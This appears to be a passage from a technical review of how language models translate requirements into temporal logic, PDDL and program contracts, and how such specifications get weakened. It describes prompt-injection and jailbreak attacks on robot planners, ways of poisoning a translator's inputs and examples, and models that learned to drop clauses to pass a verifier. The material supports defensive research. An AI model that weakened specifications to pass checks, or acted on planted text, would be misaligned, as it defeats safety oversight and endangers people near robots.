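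Quansah and Bonnah examined 100 of the undetected errors by hand. The model had given an operator the wrong scope in 41, confused temporal operators in 28, used the wrong proposition, omitted one or invented one in 17, and connected a proposition to the wrong condition in 9. The remaining 5 were other kinds of error.

The edits that weaken G ¬z or misplace the brackets in the robot's stopping rule are also scope and operator errors, but these counts do not show how often the model weakened a requirement. In the paper's example of a scope error, the model writes (p U q) → r where the reference is p U (q → r). The model's formula is stronger than the reference. If a trace violates the reference, q → r must be false in state 0, since otherwise the "until" would be satisfied at once. So q is true and r is false there, which makes p U q true and (p U q) → r false. The trace therefore violates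 the model's formula too.

The most common operator confusions can either weaken or strengthen a formula. In a positive position, replacing "until" with weak "until" weakens the formula. Replacing it with "release" strengthens the formula if the operands keep their order, because p R q requires q to hold now, which is enough to satisfy p U q.

All these errors were unintentional. A translator that misunderstands a sentence sometimes produces a contradiction, which the solver catches, but deliberately weakening a correct formula never produces one. The filters would therefore probably catch fewer than 28.4% of deliberate weakenings.

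Repairing a formula can remove the error message without making the formula correct. Only 18.4% of the outputs that the repair program changed were equivalent to the reference, compared with 29.1% of those that needed no repair. Quansah and Bonnah suggest that the repaired outputs came from harder requirements. Even so, about four in five repaired formulas were wrong.

The solver's verdicts were more useful in training. The model earned a reward for output that parsed and was neither a contradiction nor a tautology, and the reward was smaller if the output needed repair. Without this training stage, the share of equivalent formulas fell from 27.8% to 18.2%. G ¬z and F ¬z would earn the same reward, so the gain probably comes from avoiding gross errors. In Yan and colleagues' Dafny experiment, models given a similar reward for passing a verifier learned to leave out clauses.

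The general-purpose models in the comparison did worse, but all three (GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet) date from 2024. The best, Claude 3.5 Sonnet with five worked examples, wrote a well-formed formula 79.8% of the time and an equivalent one 15.4% of the time. Newer models make far fewer syntax errors, and in Newcomb and Ochoa's test of 2025 models, a parser would have caught almost none of the wrong formulas.

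### Forcing the output to be grammatical

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Before the model chooses each token, grammar-constrained decoding removes every option that would break the grammar. *Grammar-Forced Translation of Natural Language to Temporal Logic using LLMs* (English, Simon and colleagues, 2025) uses this method in a translator called GraFT. At each step, GraFT tracks the state of a parser and leaves the model between 1 and 20 permitted tokens out of a vocabulary of 32,182.

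The model gives each token v a score z(v), and its probability is proportional to exp(z(v)). If V is the set of permitted tokens, the probability after the restriction is:

p′(v) = exp(z(v)) / Σ exp(z(u)), summed over all u in V

Where the grammar permits both G and F, restricting the model to grammatical tokens leaves the ratio between their probabilities unchanged at exp(z(G)) / exp(z(F)). If the model gives F a probability of 0.45, G 0.30 and ungrammatical tokens the remaining 0.25, the restriction raises F to 0.60 and G to 0.40, so F is still more likely than G.

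GraFT also applies the restriction during training, which can change the scores themselves. After training on 2,000 examples, it reached an accuracy of at least 99.1% on each of three collections of robot commands. But these collections are repetitive, with only 39, 188 and 142 distinct formulas. When the researchers held out each collection in turn and trained GraFT on the other two, its accuracy on the held-out collection was 63.2%, 41.1% and 21.2%, compared with 60.2%, 23.1% and 14.6% for an unrestricted translator. On the hardest collection, nearly four out of five of GraFT's formulas were grammatical but wrong.

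In Quansah and Bonnah's system, removing grammar-constrained decoding lowered the share of well-formed outputs by 6.9 percentage points and the share of equivalent ones by 2.5. The repair program made up for some of the loss.

Andresel and colleagues tested several additions to four small open models on 70 requirements. The table gives the percentage of formulas that were well formed, then the percentage with the right meaning. Each column keeps the additions from the column to its left.

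| Model | Model alone | Grammar in the prompt | Constrained decoding | Similar examples in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 95.7 / 68.5 | 57.1 / 34.2 | 97.1 / 50.0 | 95.7 / 75.7 |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 51.4 / 31.4 | 17.1 / 5.7 | 85.7 / 27.1 | 92.8 / 67.1 |
| Mistral-7B | 10.0 / 7.1 | 5.7 / 1.4 | 15.7 / 5.7 | 87.1 / 38.5 |
| Phi-3-Mini-4B | 47.1 / 24.2 | 35.7 / 11.4 | 55.7 / 15.7 | 90.0 / 60.0 |

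With both the grammar in the prompt and constrained decoding, all four models wrote more well-formed formulas but fewer correct ones than they did with neither. The grammar in the prompt seems to have caused the drop in correctness, because constrained decoding by itself improved both scores. But it improved well-formedness much more than correctness, by 68.6 points compared with 21.4 for Mistral-Nemo-12B.

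The examples did the most to make the formulas match the intended meaning. For each requirement, the tool searches a small collection for similar sentences with known formulas and adds them to the prompt. These examples show what people usually mean by a phrase, information the grammar does not contain.

The examples in the collection can also affect how the tool translates new sentences. On the 36 hard sentences from the nl2spec study, *LTLGuard* produced only well-formed formulas and matched the expert's meaning in 75.0% of cases. When Andresel and colleagues removed stored examples that resembled the test sentences, 97.2% of its formulas were still well-formed, but only 50.0% had the right meaning. They also found that changing the stored formula for one example changed the tool's translation of a similar sentence. An altered example could therefore weaken new formulas without causing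 a syntax error.

Two mistranslations from tests by Andresel and colleagues weaken the intended formula in ways that syntax, type and satisfiability checks accept. For "After p, always q", the expected formula was G(p → G q), but the tool wrote G(p → X G q), which doesn't require q at the moment when p holds. For "The system shall eventually reach a safe state", the expected formula was GF safe, but the tool wrote F safe. Many readers would also choose F safe, and Andresel and colleagues present the sentence as ambiguous.

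### Solvable planning problems with the wrong goal

For a planning problem in PDDL, the counterpart of satisfiability is solvability, which means that a planner can find at least one plan. Removing a fact from the goal can only add successful final states, so every plan that delivers the parcel and locks the door still works if the goal requires only the delivery.

The low scores for PDDL translation in Dantas and colleagues' survey come from *Planetarium* (Zuo, Piedrahita Velez and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark that also measured solvability. GPT-4o translated descriptions of simple planning tasks, such as stacking blocks, into problem files. A parser accepted 96.1% of the files, and 94.4% were solvable, but only 24.8% described the right problem, so about three-quarters of the solvable files were wrong. Earlier studies had often counted a translation as correct if a planner could solve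 it. Zuo and colleagues instead compared each file with a correct one, because a valid, solvable file can have nothing to do with the user's instructions.

GPT-4o is an old model, and its errors include wrong objects and wrong starting positions as well as weakened goals. Dantas and colleagues report that the best model trained specifically for the task reached 34.2%.

In their survey, Dantas and colleagues report that leading models write well-formed LTL formulas more than 90% of the time but often miss the intended meaning. They give no overall figure for meaning, though they found no study with an error rate below 10% on open-ended tasks. The syntax figure is based on three papers about general translation into temporal logic. When three of the survey's authors repeated part of the screening, they all judged that these papers did not meet the survey's criteria, because none involves an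 agent that makes plans. Dantas and colleagues kept the papers and disclosed the problem.

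## How altered text can change the formula

An attacker who cannot edit the finished formula may still be able to change the text that a language model reads before writing it. No published study seems to have measured how often such text leads to a temporal-logic formula that is well-formed but weaker than the requirement. Dantas and colleagues treat injecting text into specification generators as an untested problem. The closest evidence comes from program contracts, reworded sentences and attacks on robots that plan without temporal logic, and applying any of it to the delivery robot's formula is an inference.

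### What the translator reads

Published prompts show what the model is usually given. In *End-to-End Abstraction-Based Control with LLM-Enhanced NL-to-LTL Translation*, Bayat, Ozay and colleagues (2026) give it a list of permitted operators, the sentence to translate and, in one of two settings, six worked examples. *Which LLM is Best for Translating Natural Language Goals to PDDL* (2026) describes a prompt with the planning domain, a list of objects, worked examples and the user's goal. Quansah and Bonnah add a definition of each proposition. A system may also retrieve documents, such as site rules, and return error messages to the model when a formula fails.

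| Input | What an attacker would need to control | Edits that could follow |
|---|---|---|
| requirement text | the message or task queue between operator and translator | any, including a missing clause |
| retrieved documents | one page in the collection that the system searches | a changed threshold, an added exception |
| worked examples | one stored pair of sentence and formula | a wrong operator or bracket in similar requirements |
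| definitions of propositions | the glossary, or the map and software behind it | a wrong proposition, or the same formula with a narrower meaning |
| error messages | the planner's output, or whatever makes planning fail | a deleted clause or a looser number |

If an attacker removes the sentence about the exclusion zone from the requirement text, a correct translation of what remains can leave out G ¬z. Comparing the formula with the altered text would not reveal the omission, so a reviewer needs a copy of the requirement that the attacker could not reach. If the attacker instead adds text that makes the model depart from the requirement, the reviewer can still compare the formula with the original sentence.

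Some evidence about worked examples comes from temporal logic itself. Changing one example affected Andresel and colleagues' translator, although they were not simulating an attack. In the test by Bayat and colleagues, the six examples raised the success rates of five models by only 0.4 to 4.0 percentage points. Those examples were correct and general, so the small gains don't show how large an effect a wrong example could have.

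Changing a definition can weaken a specification while leaving its formula unchanged. Suppose the map software used to count the robot as inside the zone when any part of it crossed the line, and now counts only its centre. Because z is negated in G ¬z, narrowing its meaning weakens the clause, which now allows nearly half the robot to be in the zone. A solver that compares the old and new formulas would miss this change because the formulas are identical.

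An attacker can also exploit an error message without writing it. If somebody marks the detour as blocked on the map, the planner will correctly report that no plan exists, and a repair program will search for a requirement to relax.

### Contracts that follow a faulty program

The best measurement of how misleading context affects a specification comes from C programs. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?*, gave language models a programming problem and an attempted solution. The models had to write a contract that a verifier could check the program against, without being told whether the program was correct. The program was wrong in 903 of the 1,403 cases, and in those cases a contract faithful to the problem should have made verification fail.

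Across three models, 185 of the 1,730 well-formed contracts for wrong programs passed. Wang and colleagues sorted these 185 by running them on test cases. They called a contract weak if it accepted most of the program's wrong answers and rejected almost none of its right ones. They called the rest misled, meaning they had followed the faulty program.

| Model | Weak | Misled |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 35 | 48 |
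| GPT-5.5 | 6 | 27 |
| DeepSeek-v4-pro | 33 | 36 |

A weak contract permits too much, while a misled one typically requires the program's wrong answer and therefore rejects the right one. Such a misled contract is neither weaker nor stronger than the requirement. Misled contracts make up 60% of the false passes, so a check that looks only for strictly weaker specifications could miss more than half of the false passes.

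The sorting is rough and agreed only moderately with human judgement, but people who labelled a sample of 150 contracts also found more misled ones (48) than weak ones (27). A larger problem is that the models always had the faulty program in their input. They never wrote contracts for the same problems from the requirement alone, so we can't tell how many of the errors the program caused.

The faulty programs were honest attempts by competitors, so the study also provides little evidence about text designed to mislead. A translator for a robot would rarely be given a C program, but it might be given an old plan, an activity log or the previous formula. If the log shows the robot crossing the exclusion zone every morning, the model might write a formula that permits the crossing, though nobody has tested this.

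### Sensitivity to wording

An attacker might change only the phrasing of a requirement. Bayat and colleagues generated 1,475 LTL formulas and gave each one four English wordings. Fixed grammar rules produced one wording, and three language models, told to preserve the exact meaning, produced one each. Human reviewers then checked the paraphrases that every tested translator had got wrong and corrected them where necessary.

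Rewriting 29.3% of all the paraphrases raised the average success rate by 9.3 points without worked examples and 10.7 points with them. Every model had failed on these sentences before, so the rise implies that the models got an average of about 32% of the rewritten ones right without examples and 37% with them.

Some of the original paraphrases may have changed the meaning, so this isn't a clean measure of sensitivity to wording. In those cases the models could have translated the sentence correctly and still failed the test. Whether the paraphrase or the translation introduced the error may matter less for security, because a busy operator who approves a sentence that looks equivalent gets the wrong formula either way. Bayat and colleagues do not report how many of the wrong formulas were weaker than the right ones.

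Moore and Shah (2025), in *Evaluating Autoformalization Robustness via Semantically Similar Paraphrasing*, found that the same rewording can help one model and hurt another. They had models translate mathematical statements into Lean, a language for formal proofs. When they replaced the original statements with paraphrases by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the share of first attempts that compiled rose from 37.5% to 47.2% for Claude and fell from 9.7% to 7.0% for GPT-4o-mini. Both models are old, and compiling shows only that a statement is well-formed.

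These studies average results over wordings that were not chosen to cause harm. An attacker would look for the most harmful wording, so the averages may understate the risk.

### Planted text in robot planning

In *When Prompts Control Robots*, Nagaraja, Bagari and Bahsi (2026) tested what happens when an attacker adds instructions. They used LLaMAR, a system in which a language model plans for household robots, in a simulated kitchen. The attacker could not see the system's prompts but could add text either to the task description or to something the robot would read in its surroundings. The researchers put the text from the surroundings directly into the robot's observations instead of having a camera read it, so they regard their success rates as an upper bound.

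In 80 runs with a single robot, the outcomes were:

- 44 runs in which the robot did what the attacker wanted and failed at its own task;
- 10 in which it did both;
- 20 in which it did neither;
- 6 in which it did only its own task.

(The first two counts seem to include runs in which the robot completed only part of the attacker's goal.) The 10 runs in which it did both are the closest to a weakened specification. In those runs, the robot would have passed a check on whether it had finished its job, just as the delivery robot still delivers its parcel when it takes the short route.

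For longer goals, it mattered where the attacker planted the text. When the text was in the observations, the robot completed 63% of a two-action goal on average, but only 15% of a four-action goal. When it was in the task description, the robot completed between 35% and 60% of the four-action goal, depending on how the attacker framed it. Nagaraja and colleagues attribute the difference to all three of LLaMAR's language-model modules reading the task description, while only the module that picks the next action reads the planted observations. A requirement sent to a translator is more like the task description than an observation.

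Text planted in one robot's observations could also affect another robot that shared the same prompt. When the text was in the first robot's observations, the second robot took harmful actions in all five runs, although its own observations were clean. The first robot never took harmful actions when the text was in the second robot's observations. Giving each robot a separate call to the model made the attacks less successful but did not eliminate them.

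A translator that puts several requirements and documents into one prompt might have the same weakness, so text planted beside one clause could change another. But the experiments used GPT-4o-mini, a small and dated model, with five runs per condition. They show that text can reach a robot's planning model and change its actions, though not how often it would turn a G into an F.

### What RoboGuard trusts

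One defence is to keep the user's text away from the model that writes the safety formula. *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (2025) describes RoboGuard, which works this way. Before the robot starts work, its designer supplies safety rules in English, such as "do not enter keep-out zones", and a description of what the robot can do. While the robot is running, a separate language model, called the "root of trust", uses the rules and a world model (a graph of the places and objects around the robot) to write a formula for each rule. RoboGuard then joins the formulas with "and".

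The planner that takes the user's instructions can be any language model, and RoboGuard treats the planner's output as potentially dangerous. A second stage translates the proposed plan into LTL as well, then searches for a plan that keeps as much of the proposal as the safety formula allows.

The tests focus on jailbreaking, in which a malicious user writes a prompt that makes the planner ignore its safety training. The main attack, RoboPAIR, uses one language model to repeatedly revise the prompt based on the planner's answers, while other models score the results. RoboGuard reduced the execution of unsafe plans from 92% to below 2.5%. *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* also reports that RoboGuard withstood adaptive attacks, which take the defence into account.

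These results are good evidence for separating the user's prompt from the safety rules. But RoboGuard still depends on the integrity of the rules, the robot's description, the world model and the root-of-trust model itself. The world model looks the most exposed, because it changes while the robot is working. If the delivery robot's exclusion zone lost its label on the graph, a correct translation of the keep-out rule would no longer include the zone. This would have the same effect as deleting G ¬z, and the second stage would enforce only what was left. The threat model is about malicious prompts, so the 2.5% figure doesn't measure the effect of a corrupted world model.

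### Judging the plan instead

Another safeguard is to have a language model judge whether the finished plan is harmful, as *PROTEA* does (Altaweel, Al Nahian and colleagues, 2026). PROTEA removes irrelevant objects from the description of the surroundings, then goes through the plan one action at a time and tracks what each action changes. Because it never reads the specification, a weakened formula cannot affect its judgment.

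To test the idea, Altaweel and colleagues inserted harmful behaviour into ordinary household plans. In the hardest cases, at least five harmless steps separated the harmful ones. When models read the whole plan at once, they caught between 50.7% (Phi-4) and 95.5% (Grok-3-mini) of the harmful plans. The step-by-step method helped the models that had done badly, but it caused many more false alarms in others. With Grok-3-mini, the share of flagged plans that were harmful fell from 92.9% to 68.9%.

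PROTEA also assumes that the judge and the description of the surroundings can be trusted, and it relies on general knowledge of what is dangerous. All the models had the most trouble with plans that threw away important items such as keys and phones, where no single action looks hazardous. The short route through the exclusion zone is probably similar, because unless the description marks the zone as forbidden, the judge's input shows only a robot driving across a floor.

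### Repair loops that loosen a requirement

A translation system could also weaken a specification without an attacker, if it keeps revising the specification until a planner accepts it. *Toward Secure and Reliable PDDL Formalization of Large Language Models* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes such a loop. A language model writes a PDDL problem file, a validator checks its form and a planner tries to solve it. If either step fails, the model receives the diagnosis and must make a minimal edit that preserves the meaning of the task. The loop ends when the planner finds a plan or after five rounds.

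In one example, a delivery problem has no solution because the file lacks a connection between two places, and adding the connection fixes it. But the planner would also find a plan if the model deleted the delivery from the file instead. Weakening a specification never removes a plan, so if a faithful repair ends the repair loop, any weaker version of it would too. If the task is impossible, only an unfaithful file can end the loop with a plan.

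Repeated rounds increase the chance of ending with a loosened specification. Suppose, using invented numbers, that in each round the model has a 30% chance of writing a faithful file that the planner can solve, a 10% chance of writing a loosened one, and a 60% chance of writing one with no solution. After one round, 10% of tasks have a loosened specification. After up to five rounds, 23% do, and 69% have a faithful one. If a task is impossible, the planner can't solve any faithful file. If the chance of a loosened file is still 10% a round, 41% of such tasks end with one, and the loop counts each as a success.

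This is an inference, and Jiang and colleagues' results don't confirm it. Adding the loop to a trained model increased the share of solvable files for all four models they tested. For three, the files also became more similar to the reference files. For the fourth, Qwen3-8B, similarity fell from 81.2% to 80.8%, too little to mean much, and its plans agreed with the reference plans more often. The similarity score counts shared facts, so it can't distinguish a lost goal from a missing road.

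The study would have had trouble detecting the effect anyway. All its test problems came from a set that a planner had already solved, so a faithful repair always existed. The training data had a similar gap, since it taught the models to avoid files that had no solution or led to much worse plans than the reference. The best plan for a looser goal is never longer than the best plan for the original, so this training would seldom penalise loosening.

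Repair prompts in other systems could add to the pressure. Huang and colleagues' prompt gives the model the error and the two PDDL files and asks it to remove the error, but does not repeat the constraint that the files should express. A prompt in *PDDLCoder* (2026) presents the files as unsolvable and asks for a fix.

*Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation* (2026) includes an instruction to prefer an interpretation that keeps the problem executable unless the text clearly rules that interpretation out. When one reading of a sentence is weaker than the other, this rule can only favour the weaker one. For example, if every path crosses A, the rule reads the earlier instruction to reach B or C while avoiding A as letting the robot cross A on its way to B.

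Wang and colleagues come closest to measuring such a drift. In one experiment, models used the verifier's messages to revise their contracts up to three times, and a language-model judge could stop the revisions even if verification had failed. For the 903 wrong programs, the number of faithful contracts rose from 220 to 291 with GPT-5.4-mini and from 204 to 257 with DeepSeek-v4-pro. With GPT-5.5 it peaked in the first round of revision and ended at 251, down from 256. Wang and colleagues suggest that further rounds may bring a contract closer to the faulty program, but a loss of five contracts is weak support for that, and the other two models improved.

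The pressure depends on what ends the loop. *Automatic Generation of Safety-compliant Linear Temporal Logic via Large Language Model* (2025) describes a loop that compares each formula with stored safety rules and returns a counterexample when the formula allows something the rules forbid. If those rules include the exclusion zone, deleting G ¬z would cause an error instead of removing one.

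## Testing the formula against protected rules and example behaviours

A check can compare the formula with a protected rule, a safety formula that an engineer writes and stores separately from the translator's output. It can also test the formula against example traces, each labelled acceptable or unacceptable. With a protected rule, a solver can check every possible trace. Examples cover only a few traces, but someone who can't read temporal logic can label them.

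### Searching for a trace that breaks the rule

Let B be the generated formula and R the protected rule. Language inclusion is the test of whether every trace that satisfies B also satisfies R. It fails exactly when some trace satisfies B ∧ ¬R, so a program can look for one:

1. Negate R and join it to B with "and".
2. Turn B ∧ ¬R into a Büchi automaton. This is a finite graph that reads a trace one state at a time, moving along an edge for each state. It accepts an infinite trace if some path for that trace visits nodes marked "accepting" infinitely often.
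3. Search for a path from the start to an accepting node that lies on a loop.
4. If there is one, the path and the loop spell out a counterexample, which B allows and R forbids. If there is none, B respects R.

If B is F ¬z and R is G ¬z, a counterexample is a trace that satisfies F ¬z ∧ F z, because the negation of G ¬z is F z. The robot must be outside the zone at one moment and inside it at another, and the automaton only has to track which of the two has occurred. If the robot is outside in state 0 and inside in state 1, the automaton reaches the "both seen" node, which is accepting and loops back to itself on every input. Any trace that begins this way is therefore a counterexample.

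For the unedited clause, we search for a trace that satisfies G ¬z ∧ F z. The automaton can take any number of steps before z holds, but G ¬z is false as soon as it does. No path reaches an accepting node, so the clause passes.

B has to be the whole specification. F d alone doesn't keep the robot out of the zone, so testing each clause separately would reject a sound specification. In the shortest counterexample for F d ∧ F ¬z ∧ G(h → X s), the robot is outside the zone in state 0, and from state 1 onwards it is inside the zone and the parcel is delivered. No real robot delivers that fast, but if the search also included a model of the map, it could return the short route instead. Leaving the map out makes the test stricter, because it then rejects formulas that are safe only on the current map.

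### Why inclusion and not equivalence

The robot's correct specification is not equivalent to G ¬z, because it also requires delivery and stopping for people. An equivalence test would reject it, along with every other specification that adds requirements to the protected rule, whereas an inclusion test allows such additions.

The inclusion check also catches edits that replace a rule without weakening it. For example, neither G(h → X ¬s) nor the stopping rule implies the other, but G(h → X ¬s) fails the check because it allows a trace in which a person is near and the robot keeps moving.

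The test misses two kinds of faulty specification. A contradictory specification passes against any rule because no trace satisfies it, so a satisfiability check has to run as well. A specification that has lost F d also passes against both safety rules, even though it allows the robot to stand still forever.

Assumptions also need care. An earlier version of the specification required the robot to obey its instructions only if it is alone again and again: GF ¬h → (F d ∧ G ¬z ∧ G(h → X s)). Tested against G ¬z, this fails even before anyone edits it, because the formula requires nothing if a person stands beside the robot forever. The protected rule needs the same assumption:

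GF ¬h → G ¬z

The original specification now passes the test. If someone strengthens its assumption to G ¬h, the test finds a trace in which one person walks past and the robot then enters the zone.

### What the search costs

For LTL, the number of nodes in the automaton can grow exponentially with the length of the formula, and the problem is PSPACE-complete, so no known algorithm avoids exponential time in the worst case. Safety rules are usually short enough for this not to matter. The automaton for the robot's edited specification needs at most 16 nodes, because it tracks at most four yes-or-no facts: whether a delivery has occurred, whether the robot has been outside the zone, whether it has been inside, and whether it must stop now. The check is harder when a tool receives R only as an automaton, because the automaton for the negation of R can be exponentially larger.

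STL adds real-valued signals. If the tool samples the run at fixed times, it can use the encoding that Buyukkocak and Aksaray describe, with one 0-or-1 variable per predicate and time step. The robot's STL specification needs 185 variables at one-second steps and 1,823 at 0.1-second steps, and the protected rule adds more. Solving time can grow exponentially with the number of variables. The test can also miss a violation between two samples. In continuous time with no limit on the length of a run, the general problem is undecidable if formulas can set exact deadlines such as F[2,2].

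The STL solver can also measure how much an edit weakens a rule. If the protected rule is G[0,60](dist ≥ 0.5) and the edited formula is G[0,60](dist ≥ 0.05), the solver can search the traces that the edited formula allows for the one with the lowest robustness under the protected rule. That trace brings the robot to 0.05 metres from a person and scores −0.45.

### AutoSafeLTL

*Automatic Generation of Safety-compliant Linear Temporal Logic via Large Language Model* presents AutoSafeLTL, a translator that uses this test. A language model turns a driving instruction into LTL. A second model, the "aligner", renames the formula's propositions to match those in the stored rules. Standard tools then convert the formula and each rule into automata and test inclusion. If the test fails, a third model, the "critic", generates an explanation of the counterexample, and the first model revises the formula.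 The loop stops when the formula passes or after 25 rounds. In the paper's worked example, the two automata had 11 and 3 nodes, and the tool found a counterexample in 38 milliseconds.

The test set contained 50 navigation tasks written by GPT, with one stored rule. Before the inclusion loop, 98% of the formulas violated the rule. None of the loop's outputs did, because it outputs only formulas that pass its check. The loop produced an output for 36 of the 50 tasks, after six rounds on average. For the other 14, a tool crashed, the rounds ran out or no formula could satisfy both the task and the rule. The paper reports that 88% of outputs kept the meaning of the instruction. Some of the others changed the meaning because the rule required it.

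The stored rule is itself a warning. As printed, it has the form

G((g ∨ r) → (r → g → l)) → G(k ∧ a)

where g means "straight for 500 metres", r "right turn", l "left turn", k "straight for 1 kilometre" and a "arrive". The paper reads it as a rule about the order of manoeuvres. If the chained arrows group to the right, as usual, the formula is equivalent to:

F(r ∧ g ∧ ¬l) ∨ G(k ∧ a)

A car satisfies this rule if, at least once, it turns right and drives straight at the same moment without turning left. That moment could always come later, so no finite drive violates the rule. The rule is therefore a liveness property, whichever way the arrows are grouped. The experiment thus shows that the loop enforces whatever rule it receives, but it provides little evidence about road safety or how often a translator's first attempt is dangerous.

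The aligner is a second weak point. Its prompt contains the formula, a list of proposition names without definitions, and an instruction to replace any proposition "similar" to one in the list. Without the aligner, the system produced an output for only about 5% of tasks.

Suppose a site has one zone around a metal press and another around a charging station, and the protected rule G ¬z refers to the press zone. If the translator writes "never in_zone" for the charging station, the aligner may rename in_zone to z. The formula then becomes G ¬z and passes the inclusion test. If the map software still computes z from the charging station's boundary, the planner can send the robot into the press zone. The inclusion test is valid only if each letter has the same definition in both formulas, so someone has to check the definitions separately.

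### Traces that separate a rule from its edits

A trace separates two formulas if it satisfies one and violates the other. A weakened formula still accepts every example of good behaviour, so a test set also needs examples of bad behaviour to separate the weakened formula from the original.

A solver can generate the candidate traces. For each edit on a list, it searches for a trace that satisfies the edited formula but not the original. If the edit strengthens or replaces the original, the solver also searches for a trace that satisfies the original but not the edited formula. Two principles keep the set of traces small. Each bad trace should violate only one clause, because if it violates two and an edit weakens only one of them, the intact clause still rejects the trace and the damage goes undetected. The violation should also be slight, because a near miss satisfies more weakened versions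 of the formula than a gross violation does.

Six traces cover the main LTL edits to the robot's specification. No human is near unless the table mentions one.

| Trace | Correct result | Edits it exposes |
|---|---|---|
| The robot is in the zone in state 3 only, then delivers | reject | zone clause deleted; G ¬z becomes F ¬z, FG ¬z or GF ¬z; ban starts only at delivery |
| A human is near in state 4 only; the robot moves in state 5, stops in state 6, then delivers | reject | stopping rule deleted; X s becomes F s or X ¬s; h becomes h ∧ d or h ∧ z; brackets lost |
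| The robot delivers by the detour, then enters the zone in state 12 | reject | ban ends at delivery |
| The robot delivers; a human is near in state 12 only, and the robot moves in state 13 and stops in state 14 | reject | h becomes h ∧ ¬d |
| The robot never leaves its starting point | reject | F d deleted or changed to F ¬d; "or" between delivery and the safety rules |
| A human is near in state 4 only; the robot stops in state 5 and delivers in state 11 | accept | G ¬z becomes G z; h becomes ¬h; X s becomes X ¬s |

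In the second trace, the robot stops one step late. A trace in which the robot never stopped near the person until it parked would still expose F s, but not an edit that allows the robot two steps to stop instead of one.

Two traces expose all six numerical edits to the STL specification in the earlier table. In the first, a person comes within 0.49 metres at second 60 while the robot stands still, which exposes a lower distance threshold and a shorter first window. In the second, the only close approach is a person at 1.49 metres at second 60, and the robot slows to 0.11 metres per second within two seconds but does not reach 0.1 until slightly later. This trace exposes a shorter second window, a smaller trigger distance, a longer deadline and a higher speed limit. Both traces have a robustness of −0.01 under the original specification, so an edit that moves a threshold by less than 0.01,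 such as from 0.5 to 0.495, can still go undetected.

No finite set of traces can catch every edit. An attacker who has seen the traces can write an exception that none of them triggers, such as letting a ban lapse after state 20. An inclusion test against the protected rule would find that exception. Traces are therefore most useful where nobody has written a protected rule, or for checking that the rule means what the operator wants.

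### Traces from competing translations

Saha, Woodlief and colleagues (2026), in *NEUROSTAR*, generate separating traces without a reference formula. Their tool, NeuroSTAR, obtains four candidate formulas from two language models, each at two settings for randomness. It uses LTL on finite traces, so each candidate becomes an ordinary finite automaton. For candidate i, with automaton Dᵢ, the tool builds two difference automata:

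Uᵢ = Dᵢ minus the union of the others

Vᵢ = the union of the others minus Dᵢ

The automaton Uᵢ accepts the traces that only candidate i allows, and the automaton Vᵢ accepts those that candidate i forbids but another candidate allows. The tool picks a few short traces from each automaton, choosing ones that cover as many of its edges as possible. Language models then judge whether each trace fits the English requirement, and the generators use these judgments to revise their formulas.

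If one candidate contains F ¬z and the rest contain G ¬z, the tool can show the judge an example in which a robot starts outside the zone and then enters it. The judge then decides whether "never enter the zone" permits that, which is much easier than deciding whether a whole formula is right.

On six versions of four existing benchmarks, between 75.8% and 100% of NeuroSTAR's formulas were correct. Its accuracy ranged from 0.7 percentage points below to 5.4 points above the average for the same models prompted once with the same examples. Most of the accuracy therefore came from the models, and the trace comparison added at most a few points.

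Saha and colleagues also translated 108 sections of Virginia's driving law, which average 273 words and have no reference formulas. For 106 of the results, people looked at one of the shortest traces that violated the formula and judged whether it also broke the law, which it did in 89 cases. This test can find formulas that forbid something legal, but it can detect almost no weakening. If a rule against entering the zone is weakened to F ¬z, the only way to violate the formula is to stay in the zone throughout. Anyone would agree that this breaks the rule, so F ¬z would pass the test.

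If all the candidates share an error, their difference automata accept no traces, so none can expose the error. Saha and colleagues accept this risk because the models in their tests rarely agreed on a wrong formula. Altered text is a different case because the generators and judges all read it, so it can lead them all to the same error.

### Mutants and certificates for program contracts

Software engineers can test program contracts in a related way. Mutation testing makes small changes to a program, and each changed version is called a mutant. It is usually used to evaluate test suites, and a suite that fails to detect many mutants is a poor one. *MutDafny* (Amaral, Mendes and Campos, 2025) applies the idea to contracts by using a verifier to check whether each mutant still meets the unchanged contract. If it does, the contract may be too weak.

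One of their programs returns the elements that two arrays have in common. Its contract requires every returned element to be in both arrays, but doesn't require the program to return all such elements. Deleting the block that adds elements to the result leaves a program that always returns an empty list, and the verifier accepts it.

Their tool applies 40 kinds of mutation. They ran it on 794 Dafny programs, examined 284 surviving mutants by hand and found five weak contracts. Many surviving mutants are harmless, because a mutant can behave exactly like the original program. The share of mutants that the verifier rejects, called the mutation score, is therefore only a rough guide to a contract's strength.

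*DafnyCert* (Silva, Amaral and colleagues, 2026) replaces the score with evidence that anyone can recheck. A certificate of weakness consists of a second program that meets the same contract as the original and an input on which the two programs give different outputs. For example, the contract for a method that computes how many rungs to add to a ladder requires only that the answer be at least 0. The certificate contains a program that always returns 0 and a ladder for which the original returns 462. These certificates resemble the witnesses in Agrawal's Verus study, but *DafnyCert* uses a search program to find them.

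A certificate of strength proves that the contract allows only one output for each input. The tool wraps the method in a small program that calls it twice on the same input and asserts that the results are equal. Dafny checks each call using only the method's contract, so it can prove the assertion only if the contract determines the result.

Silva and colleagues certified 3,910 methods, of which 3,323 (85%) had weak contracts. That proportion isn't typical of verified software, because most of the methods come from a benchmark whose makers had a language model write one strong and one weak contract for each problem. The errors in the labels are more informative. In the benchmark's single-method files, 70.2% of the contracts labelled "strong" were weak. In a smaller collection labelled by people, the certificates contradicted 20 of 218 labels, and in 19 of those cases people had labelled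 a weak contract strong.

A robot's safety specification usually needs to permit more than one behaviour. A sound one lets the planner choose among many routes, so it is weak by this definition. A strong contract can also be wrong, if the one output it allows is not the one the author wanted. The certificate of weakness applies better to robots than the definition does. The counterexample from an inclusion test serves the same purpose, since anyone can evaluate B and R on that trace and confirm that B allows it and R forbids it.

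Mutation scores carry over too, but a high score can hide a weakened rule. The table of LTL traces contains five that the specification should reject. After G ¬z becomes F ¬z, the specification still rejects three of them, a poor score of 60%. If an engineer instead generates 100 bad traces by mutating good plans, and only five of them enter the zone, the edited specification scores 95% even though it accepts all five that enter the zone.

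### Freezing a specification after review

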